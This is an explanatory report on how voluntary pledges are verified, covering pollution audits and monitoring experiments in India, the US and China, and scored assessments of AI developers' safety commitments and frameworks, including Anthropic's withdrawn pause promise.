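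For example, suppose a company emits 100 tonnes, the first tonne costs $1 to cut, and each further tonne costs $1 more than the last. With a carbon price of $40 a tonne, it cuts 40 tonnes and emits 60. An identical company in a state with no carbon price sets a voluntary target of 60 tonnes, because its managers value each tonne of cuts at $40 for the sake of its reputation, and it also emits 60. A researcher who compared the two and overlooked the carbon price would conclude that the second company's target had achieved nothing, when it accounted for all 40 tonnes of cuts. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because the first company could announce a "voluntary" target of 60 tonnes and take credit for cuts that the carbon price had already made worthwhile.

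Aldy and colleagues also made a first attempt to measure the effect, using 257 industrial facilities that had to report their greenhouse gas emissions to EPA from 2011 to 2023. Emissions were 0.2% lower when a facility's owner had a target, but the margin of error runs from about 7% lower to 7% higher. Aldy and colleagues found no clear effect from California's legally binding carbon price in the same data either, so the test was probably too weak to detect a modest effect of either the price or a target. They present the estimates as an illustration, not as evidence of cause.

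Aldy and colleagues' database of targets at 2,986 US companies reveals more about the pledges themselves. Among companies that had set at least one target, 83% had revised one before it fell due. About 15% of the revisions made the target more ambitious and 42% made it less so. The electricity company Xcel Energy missed a target for 2012 and another for 2017, then promised to cut emissions by 80% by 2030. Aldy and colleagues themselves identified the two misses, using emissions data for individual generating units.

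The database also casts some doubt on research that relies on CDP, because 58% of the companies with targets in 2023 appeared only in the database, which Aldy and colleagues compiled from the companies' own publications. US-listed companies still have no standard duty to disclose their targets or their emissions. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a climate disclosure rule in 2024, suspended it almost immediately because of lawsuits, and signalled in May 2026 that it would rescind it.

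Pledges to reach net zero emissions by around mid-century are harder to judge, since companies can put off most of the work for decades. *Corporate Net Zero Targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) reports that, of 1,974 large companies, 34 had such a pledge in 2019 and 1,276 had one in 2024. It compares companies before and after pledging with similar companies that had not pledged, and finds little evidence of large or immediate cuts in emissions. The estimates mostly point towards lower emissions but are imprecise. Some of the more demanding management practices did improve, especially at companies that pledged early, but the improvement often began before the pledge, which looks more like self-selection than an effect of pledging.

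*Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) describes rollbacks of corporate climate pledges as the exception. But some AI developers are finding theirs harder to keep. DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025* cites a report by two environmental groups that rated the climate strategies of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as "poor" and noted that AI's growth was driving up energy use.

### Where voluntary schemes did better

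From 1996, Denmark taxed industry's carbon dioxide emissions but refunded almost all of the tax to energy-intensive companies that signed an energy-efficiency agreement. According to Resources, a company first had to complete a verified energy audit, then had three years to carry out every measure the audit showed to be profitable enough. If it didn't, it had to repay the whole refund. Evaluations found reductions of 2% to 8%, though the higher figure comes from a small number of companies.

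German industry's pledge of 1995 had no such conditions at first. Companies promised to cut fuel consumption by up to 20% from 1987 levels by 2005, and had met most of the commitments by 2000. But Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2007), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs*, cite figures showing that the pledge required improvements of only 1.3% a year, although industry had managed 2.3% a year from 1970 to 1993. In the cement industry, the only one with enough data to check, efficiency improved no faster under the pledge than over the previous two decades.

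The strongest claim for self-regulation comes from nuclear power. US operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which assessed its own members' plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the commission, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute's job may also have been easier because it had few members and they faced less competition than chemical companies did.

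| Scheme | What companies promised | Who measured | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | To follow management codes | Companies, in compulsory TRI reports | Nobody outside | Members improved no faster than others, perhaps more slowly |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | The same, with a certified management system | Companies, in compulsory TRI reports | Certifiers, who examined the system | No detectable effect on emissions or accidents |
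| US greenhouse gas registry | No set level of cuts | Companies, which chose what to report | Nobody outside | Reported cuts, but rising total emissions |
| ARET | Cuts from a base year of their choice | Companies | Nobody outside | 67% reported cut, about half of it before launch |
| Climate targets for 2020 | Cuts of their own choosing | Companies | No common check | 61% reported success, 31% stopped reporting |
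| Danish energy agreements | To carry out worthwhile energy savings | Energy auditors | Audits needed verification, and the state could reclaim the tax | Reductions of 2% to 8% |
| Nuclear operators' institute | To meet safety standards | The institute | A regulator with power to close plants | Lower accident risk, in Rees's judgement |

In the last two schemes, an outsider checked what each company had done, and a public body could penalise failure. Two cases are too few to say which of these mattered more. Resources reports that voluntary energy programmes in several countries typically had an effect of around 5%, and that those with strong incentives did only slightly better per participant than those with weak ones. Strong incentives mainly persuaded more companies to take part.

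Numerical goals and regular reports did not guarantee success without such backing. EPA's Strategic Goals Program for metal finishers, which ran from 1998 to 2002, had seven goals, including halving water use and cutting releases of organic chemicals by 90%. An independent centre surveyed members every year but did not give EPA data that identified individual facilities. Brouhle and colleagues found no robust evidence that joining reduced emissions, although a later version of their study found that members made greater progress towards the end. The threat of a strict new wastewater rule was associated with lower emissions among both members and non-members. EPA exempted the industry from that rule in 2003, a decision the industry's trade association called "the achievement of a generation".

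An Ohio scheme suggests that attention from a regulator can have a similar effect. In 2007 the state's environmental agency invited 100 of its largest emitters to join the Tox-Minus Initiative, and 44 of them joined, along with nine others. Griffiths and colleagues found that the invited plants cut their air emissions significantly whether or not they joined. Some of that drop might have happened anyway, since the agency picked plants that had high emissions in 2005, and unusually high figures tend to fall on their own. But if the invitation itself led plants to cut emissions, EPA's 33/50 letters are more likely to have influenced companies that never joined.

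## Field experiments on auditing polluters

Unlike a comparison of different schemes, a randomised experiment can isolate the effect of changing how outsiders check companies. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran one with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat in 2009 and 2010, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They changed how auditors were chosen and paid at about half of 473 plants and left the old system in place at the rest.

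### Auditors chosen by the plants

Gujarat's High Court introduced compulsory audits in 1996 because ordinary inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant with high pollution potential had to hire a private audit firm every year. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent their report to the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certificate every two years, could lose it for inaccurate reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure.

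The plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more work. Prices suggest that many auditors weren't taking the measurements. Plants under the old system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry then asked the High Court to scrap the audits, arguing that the regulator wasn't following up on them, but the court refused.

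### What the experiment changed

The study covered the 473 small and medium-sized plants subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Of these, 233 moved to a new system and 240 stayed on the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not refuse. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Teams from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew about these checks, but in the first year their pay did not depend on the results.

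In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the repeat readings. They averaged these scores separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two figures. An auditor whose readings all matched the repeat readings scored zero. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

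Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants on the old system. The auditors there had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay. Duflo and colleagues could therefore check how accurate ordinary audits were.

### False passes

The legal limit for particles in chimney gases was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met it, and 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the second teams measured the same plants, 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% exceeded the limit.

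The repeat readings did not bunch just below the limit, as they would have if plants had spent only enough on pollution control to pass narrowly. The bunching in the auditors' readings is more likely to come from invented figures, because an auditor who makes up a figure has good reason to choose one that passes without looking remarkable.

The table compares the two systems. The figures for all pollutants combine several of the study's estimates, so they are approximate.

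| Share of readings | Old system, auditors | Old system, repeat checks | New system, auditors | New system, repeat checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, all pollutants | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| At 75–100% of the limit, all pollutants | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| At 75–100% of the limit, particles only | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors passed 29 percentage points more readings than the second teams did. Under the new system, the gap was about 5 points, roughly 80% smaller. Some false reporting continued, with auditors still placing too many particle readings just under the limit.

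Cheating by the plants, rather than the auditors, may explain some of the gap but can't explain most of it. Auditors made appointments, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day and switch them off before the second team arrived. But auditors on the new system also made appointments, and their gap was much smaller.

Hiring more honest auditors does not explain the improvement either. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to pass under the new one.

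### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants on the new system. Most of this difference came from water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the cuts came from the dirtiest plants. For example, plants that discharged their wastewater without further treatment averaged 191 milligrams per litre of biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations, or about 43 milligrams per litre, would still leave the average plant at about five times the limit.

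The dirtiest plants were also the most likely to face severe penalties if auditors reported their pollution honestly. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when plants were less than 50% over the limit. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had lost its power or water at least once.

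The pollution result is less certain than the result on false passes. The margin of error runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about 0.4 standard deviations, and part of the estimated reduction comes from a few very dirty plants on the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

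### Which parts of the package mattered

The plants on the new system got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The sample of 473 plants was too small to get meaningful results from testing each change separately.

They argue that some of the changes would have done little alone. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take higher pay without reporting more accurately. Repeat checks would be a weak deterrent if plants could still choose their auditors, because lenient auditors would still get more business. Randomly assigning auditors would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

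Bonuses for accurate auditing were the only part of the new system that started later. Reported pollution at plants on the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, which suggests that they made auditors more truthful. But all the auditors on the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

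Gujarat reformed its audits in 2015, and J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes the new guidelines as requiring random assignment and a second check of auditors' work. India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. They bar auditors with financial or family ties to a project. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't address conflicts of interest that arise from how auditors are paid, and that they leave fees to any guidelines the central government may issue. The experiment tested random assignment only together with central payment, so it doesn't show how well the national rules will work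 if plants keep paying their auditors.

### Measuring on a known timetable

An accurate measurement can still mislead if the polluter knows when it will be taken. To save money, the US lets many monitors of airborne particles run only one day in six, on a schedule that EPA publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Zou used satellite images to check air quality on the other five days. The schedule is unrelated to the weather or the working week, so air quality should be the same on monitored and unmonitored days unless someone is responding to the schedule.

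The satellite data covered the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on other days, about the same as the usual weekday-weekend difference. The gap rose to more than 7% when the county's fine-particle pollution had been above the level of the annual standard the month before. A county that fails the standard faces tighter controls on its factories and can lose federal highway money.

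Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around monitors that mostly followed the same calendar but measured other hazardous pollutants, for which there was no legal limit to enforce. When one-in-six-day monitors closed, the gap around them disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored. These results make it hard to attribute the gap to chance or to a quirk of the satellite.

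Some of the gaming probably involved local governments, which are responsible for meeting the standard. Cities were 10% more likely to issue an air quality warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running. In *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) looked for a cruder tactic, shutting a monitor down when bad air is expected. They tested more than 1,300 US monitors for shutdowns that coincided with local pollution alerts and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

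China's central government suspected local officials of tampering with pollution readings, so it automated the monitors. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared reported pollution just before and after each city's monitors were automated. Reported levels of coarse particles immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. Cities switched on different days, so a sudden worsening of the air is very unlikely to explain the rise.

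More frequent monitoring seems to help. Zou found no significant gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days around monitors that ran one day in three. But EPA estimated in 1993 that a daily monitor cost about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for one that ran every sixth day. Monitoring on random dates would be another remedy, though Zou warns that local governments might learn the dates in advance and pass them on.

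### Complaining in public

Good measurements don't guarantee that anyone will act on them. China also requires its largest industrial polluters to run automatic monitors, which send hourly readings to regulators and public websites. These 24,620 plants produce over 75% of the country's industrial emissions. More than a third of them broke a pollution limit in 2019, although regulators could see the violations as they happened.

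Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, tested whether complaints made a difference. Each plant was randomly assigned a type of response, and for eight months in 2020 volunteers watched for violations and responded accordingly. For one-seventh of plants, they did nothing. For five-sevenths, they complained privately by contacting the local regulator or phoning the company. For the remaining seventh, they posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and tagged the regulator. They made 2,941 complaints in all.

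On an average day, 0.94% of the plants in the group without complaints were in violation. Private complaints reduced the rate by about 24% and public ones by about 62%, although both kinds were worded much the same. Public complaints also lowered the concentration of sulphur dioxide in plants' emissions by 12.2%, and chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, by 3.7%. Private complaints had no significant effect on either.

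Regulators learned nothing new about pollution from the complaints, so the difference must come from the publicity. To test this, the researchers paid a promotion company to add about ten likes and shares to a random half of the Weibo posts, which otherwise averaged fewer than one. Regulators were 40% more likely to reply to the promoted posts and nearly 65% more likely to show that they had inspected the plant. Buntaine and colleagues argue that local officials usually tolerate some pollution to support economic growth, but fear that their careers will suffer if it leads to unrest.

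A regulator with limited staff might have focused on the plants named in complaints and neglected the rest. The researchers therefore varied the share of plants eligible for complaints, from 70% in some cities to 95% in others. Plants outside the complaint groups did not clearly pollute more in the cities with more complaints. Sulphur dioxide in the air was about 3.5% lower in those cities, though the evidence for this is weaker. The air readings came from monitors that the companies didn't control, which makes it less likely that plants had simply tampered with their own monitors.

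The newspaper advertisement naming the largest US polluters seems to have influenced companies directly, whereas publicity in China seems to have worked by making regulators enforce existing limits.

### What carries over to other industries

The conflict of interest in Gujarat can arise wherever a company chooses and pays whoever checks it, as with the certifiers in Responsible Care and potentially with the evaluators of AI models. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly. They caution that their results may not apply to other markets, and that the details of a reform would have to change there. In accounting, for example, an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so it may be better to assign one for several years. Where a few large auditors dominate a market, they have more reputation to lose, although recent American experience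 suggests that reputation isn't enough without regulation.

Repeat checks are harder to transfer to AI. Two teams with the same instruments should get similar readings from the same chimney a few days apart, so if an auditor's figures are consistently lower than the second team's, the auditor is probably at fault. In a field without standard tests, two honest auditors could easily disagree. Paying auditors to match the second team's results might encourage them to guess those results.

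The fall in pollution depended on the law as well as on the audits. Gujarat's plants had legal limits on pollution, and the regulator could cut off their electricity. Under 33/50, repeat measurements could have shown whether the reported reductions were real, but a company that missed its target would have risked little more than embarrassment. Publicity might have added pressure, though the Chinese experiment tested publicity only where officials could already punish the polluter.

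Companies in any industry can prepare for a test if they know when it is coming and have something to lose from the result. Surprise checks are the obvious remedy, but they require access that the company can't easily refuse. In Gujarat the regulator supported the experiment, which presumably helped the second teams enter the plants.

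## AI pledges scored from published documents

Most people who have tried to judge AI developers' pledges have lacked the access needed for surprise checks. They have worked from what the companies publish, such as blog posts, safety frameworks and "model cards", which describe a new model's tests and limits. This method can cover many companies, and readers can check the scores against the sources, but the scores depend on what each company chose to write down.

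### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the White House commitments. On each of 30 indicators, a company scored 1 if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if not. The evidence runs to the end of 2024. Two of the four researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, then settled the rest in discussion with the other two. They attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

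The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple lowest at 13%. Apple signed only in July 2024, so it had five months to produce evidence, while the others had at least 15. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
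| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

The 92% score for watermarks is inflated because companies whose models produce no images or sound automatically got full marks. The eight companies whose models produce images or sound averaged 84%, which is still the highest score for any commitment.

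On the security of model weights, 11 companies scored zero, and the highest score was 67% (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI). Wang and colleagues give an average of 23% for this commitment, which includes Palantir as meeting all three indicators, although their text lists it among the companies that scored zero. The overall average is about 53% whichever score is used for Palantir.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it doesn't show that a company broke its pledge. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights well but not disclose how, to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories mostly don't develop models and so have few weights to protect. Still, at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three security indicators, so the need for secrecy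 can't fully excuse the others.

A score of 1 can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was doing something contradictory elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. In other cases, the scoring was stricter than the company's own assessment. Salesforce, for example, cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but got no point because it did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems. Because errors are possible in both directions, 53% is not an estimate of the share of promises that companies kept.

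The study also cannot show whether the pledges changed what companies did, because it has no scores from before the companies signed or for companies that never signed. To supplement their own reading, the researchers ran an automated search for anything each company had done since the start of 2023, about six months before the first pledges. A company could therefore earn points for work it did before signing, much as 33/50 members got credit for cuts they made in 1989 and 1990. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway.

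The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better matched what the first group was already doing, which would be another case of self-selection.

### What the safety frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the promises in twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0%, if the framework didn't mention the practice, to 100%, if it covered the practice to the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

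Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are low partly because the standard is very demanding. They also calculated that a framework combining the best provision any of the twelve companies had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, so a company with the median score could triple it by adopting commitments its competitors had already made.

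All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" instead of measurable terms. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

These scores rate only the text of the frameworks, not compliance. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. A company could also score well for a clearly defined threshold that was too high to catch a dangerous model in time. The paper also discloses a possible conflict of interest. SaferAI, the non-profit where the work was done, had helped to write the framework of G42, the company that came third.

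Scores like these can go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% was for version 2.2 of its framework, which it replaced in February 2026.

### Changes that developers don't announce

When a developer revises its framework, it usually publishes an account of the changes, such as a changelog or a blog post. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much a reader would learn from that account alone. The study traces 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers. It counts a change as material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the company will disclose or what happens as a result.

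Each material change then falls into one of three groups. It is announced (*A*) if the account tells the reader that this commitment, or this class of commitments, changed in this direction. It is partially announced (*P*) if the account mentions the commitment, or the kind of commitment, without saying how it changed. It is silent (*S*) if the account doesn't mention it at all. If *M* is the total number of material changes, the "silent revision rate" is:

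- under the strict standard, (*S* + *P*) / *M*;
- under the lenient standard, *S* / *M*.

Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 is a small example, with five material changes. In the version history and changelog, three were announced, one was partially announced and one was not mentioned. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partially announced one, is therefore 2/5, or 40%. The lenient rate, which excludes it, is 1/5, or 20%. But Anthropic also published a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, which showed all five changes, so Zhu puts the rate for redlined revisions at zero.

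Eight of the 12 pairs had an account but no redline, and they contained 392 material changes. Of these, 64% were silent under the strict standard and 30% under the lenient one. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of its revisions. Treating xAI's 88 changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71%, but the 64% also leaves out five Anthropic revisions that came with redlines.

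Developers weakened, removed or relocated 75% of the existing commitments that changed materially. A relocated commitment survived only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. Developers were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the silent share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight pairs.

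One example of a weakening is Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The original version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but the revised version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In its announcement, Google DeepMind described its capability levels as "sharpened".

However, the 75% leaves out new commitments. Across all 12 pairs, Zhu's table shows 230 commitments weakened, removed or relocated, 77 strengthened and 173 added. On that count, slightly under half of all material changes made the frameworks weaker. Developers also left many improvements unannounced, as 122 of the 252 changes that were silent under the strict standard were strengthenings or additions. A simple count can't show whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because it gives the loss of a promise to stop development the same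 weight as a minor change to who reviews a report.

The coding is another weakness. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the first round, and different Claude models or fresh runs of the same one did all the reliability checks. No human other than Zhu coded the changes. In a sample of 50 commitments, two other Claude models mostly agreed with Zhu about which changes were material and in which direction they went. Agreement was much lower on whether the developer had announced a change, at about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for tentative conclusions.

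Most of those disagreements were over whether a change was fully or only partially announced, which affects the strict rate but not the lenient one. The effect seems modest, since the two models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%. Another weakness is that a model made by Anthropic helped to code Anthropic's revisions, which account for 165 of the 392 changes. There is no sign that this skewed the results, but an independent human coder would be a better check.

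The rate also depends on what one counts. Counting sections of a document instead of individual commitments lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Without similar figures for standards in other industries, nobody knows whether 64% is unusually high. Zhu doesn't claim that developers were hiding anything, and the people who write a changelog may just be more interested in what they have added.

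### Anthropic's pause commitment

The best-known retreat from an AI pledge was public. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes what Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the original text said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

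Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades published by a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, describes the replacement as "consideration" of a pause, depending on what competitors do.

GovAI attributes two reasons to Anthropic. The first is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, it loses its influence and the world may be no safer. The second is that the old commitments created perverse incentives. A company that must stop when its model crosses a threshold has a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it.

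The critics' main reply is about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In an online discussion titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, critics recall that staff had spoken of the policy as binding the company to the mast. One critic quotes an earlier description of this kind of commitment, which said that developers would delay their work if needed, and thinks it would be strange to read into it an unstated exception for when competitors don't delay.

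Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't following similar ones, so the change was within its own rules. But a promise to pause unilaterally matters most when competitors are carrying on, and they were when Anthropic withdrew it. Anyone who relied on the promise without reading the conditions had good reason to feel misled.

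Readers can miss much of what changes even in a well-publicised revision. Zhu counted 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 were new. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, but 58 of the changes were silent under the strict standard and 27 under the lenient one. For example, it never identified that it had removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, which was the largest.

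The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also covers reporting in more detail, with sections on risk reports, what the company may redact from them, and outside review. This could eventually give the public more to check than the old promise did, but it gives less assurance that Anthropic would stop.

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But all three made their support conditional on other companies stopping too, and none offered to go first. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system has begun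 to erode before governments have built a durable alternative.

### Two broader indexes

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies on how much they disclose about their main AI models, including the training data, the computing power and how people use the models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025.

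Much of this drop could come from changes to the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's official page, the team added new indicators and made several existing ones harder to satisfy. It also scored some secretive companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14. Much of the rise from 37 to 58 in 2024 came from an earlier change of method, which let companies send the researchers information they had never published.

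Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Among companies that the index scored in both years, Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, so the addition of new companies can't explain all of the decline. Separating real changes from changes in the index would require rescoring the 2024 disclosures on the 2025 indicators.

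The Future of Life Institute's index is broader still. For the Summer 2026 edition, a panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. On a scale where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0, Anthropic averaged 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for preparing to manage extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

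This index uses company documents as well as results from safety benchmarks run by outsiders, press reports of harm, and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. But the institute says it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. The reviewers decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Companies get credit on some indicators for things other than safety practice, such as answering the institute's survey or endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be made safe.

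### Where the scores agree

| Scoring | What it covers | Companies | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments | 16 | 13% to 83% | 53% |
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of safety frameworks | 12 | 8% to 34% | 18% (median) |
| Wan and colleagues | Disclosures about each company's main model | 13 | 14 to 95 out of 100 | 41 |
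| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices, plans and results | 9 | 0.33 to 2.66 out of 4.3 | 1.27 |

Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places in three of these scorings, with Anthropic first in all but Wang and colleagues', where OpenAI led. The exception was the transparency index, which IBM led with 95, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon all came in the middle. Yet IBM scored only 53% on the White House commitments and has not published a safety framework of the usual kind. A company can be open about how it built a model without promising much about what it will do if the model is dangerous. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind on the text of its framework, but well below it in the Future of Life Institute's grades.

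Assessors agree more about what is missing. Stelling and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers both found vague thresholds, weak independent oversight and commitments that had weakened over time. Wan and colleagues found that companies often publish safety test results without enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

But these findings are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and the evidence behind them, from SaferAI. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index, and the study borrowed its method from the index. All the teams also read many of the same documents, so they would all miss anything a company had withheld or misreported.

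### How the scores fare on the three tests

These scores are weakest on accuracy, because a company that exaggerates its safety work in public will score better. Companies also reported the TRI figures themselves, but researchers could compare those figures with air-monitor readings and birth records. The outside benchmarks in the Future of Life Institute's index are a partial equivalent. They can show that a model behaves badly, but not whether a company protected its weights or ran the tests it described.

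The main problem in attributing companies' scores to their pledges is the lack of a comparison group. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed the White House commitments, and Stelling and colleagues scored only those that had published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's index includes two companies that never signed the Seoul commitments, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They averaged 0.67, while the seven signatories averaged 1.45. But that difference comes entirely from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The other three signatories (xAI, Mistral and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI) averaged 0.62, slightly less than the two companies that hadn't signed.

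The companies are too few and too different for either comparison to show much about the effect of signing. Researchers who studied 33/50 had thousands of non-members to work with and still disagreed about the effect of joining. Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the EU's code of practice were slightly more transparent than other companies, but this could be because more open companies were more willing to sign.

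The scores mostly measure what companies disclose or promise, which may have little to do with how dangerous their models are. In the White House study, joining a forum for sharing information counts as much as having a programme to detect staff who might steal model weights. The 33/50 total was also unweighted, but researchers could correct for that with toxicity weights. AI pledges have no common quantity to measure, so nobody can add up what the companies promised and compare it with what they did.

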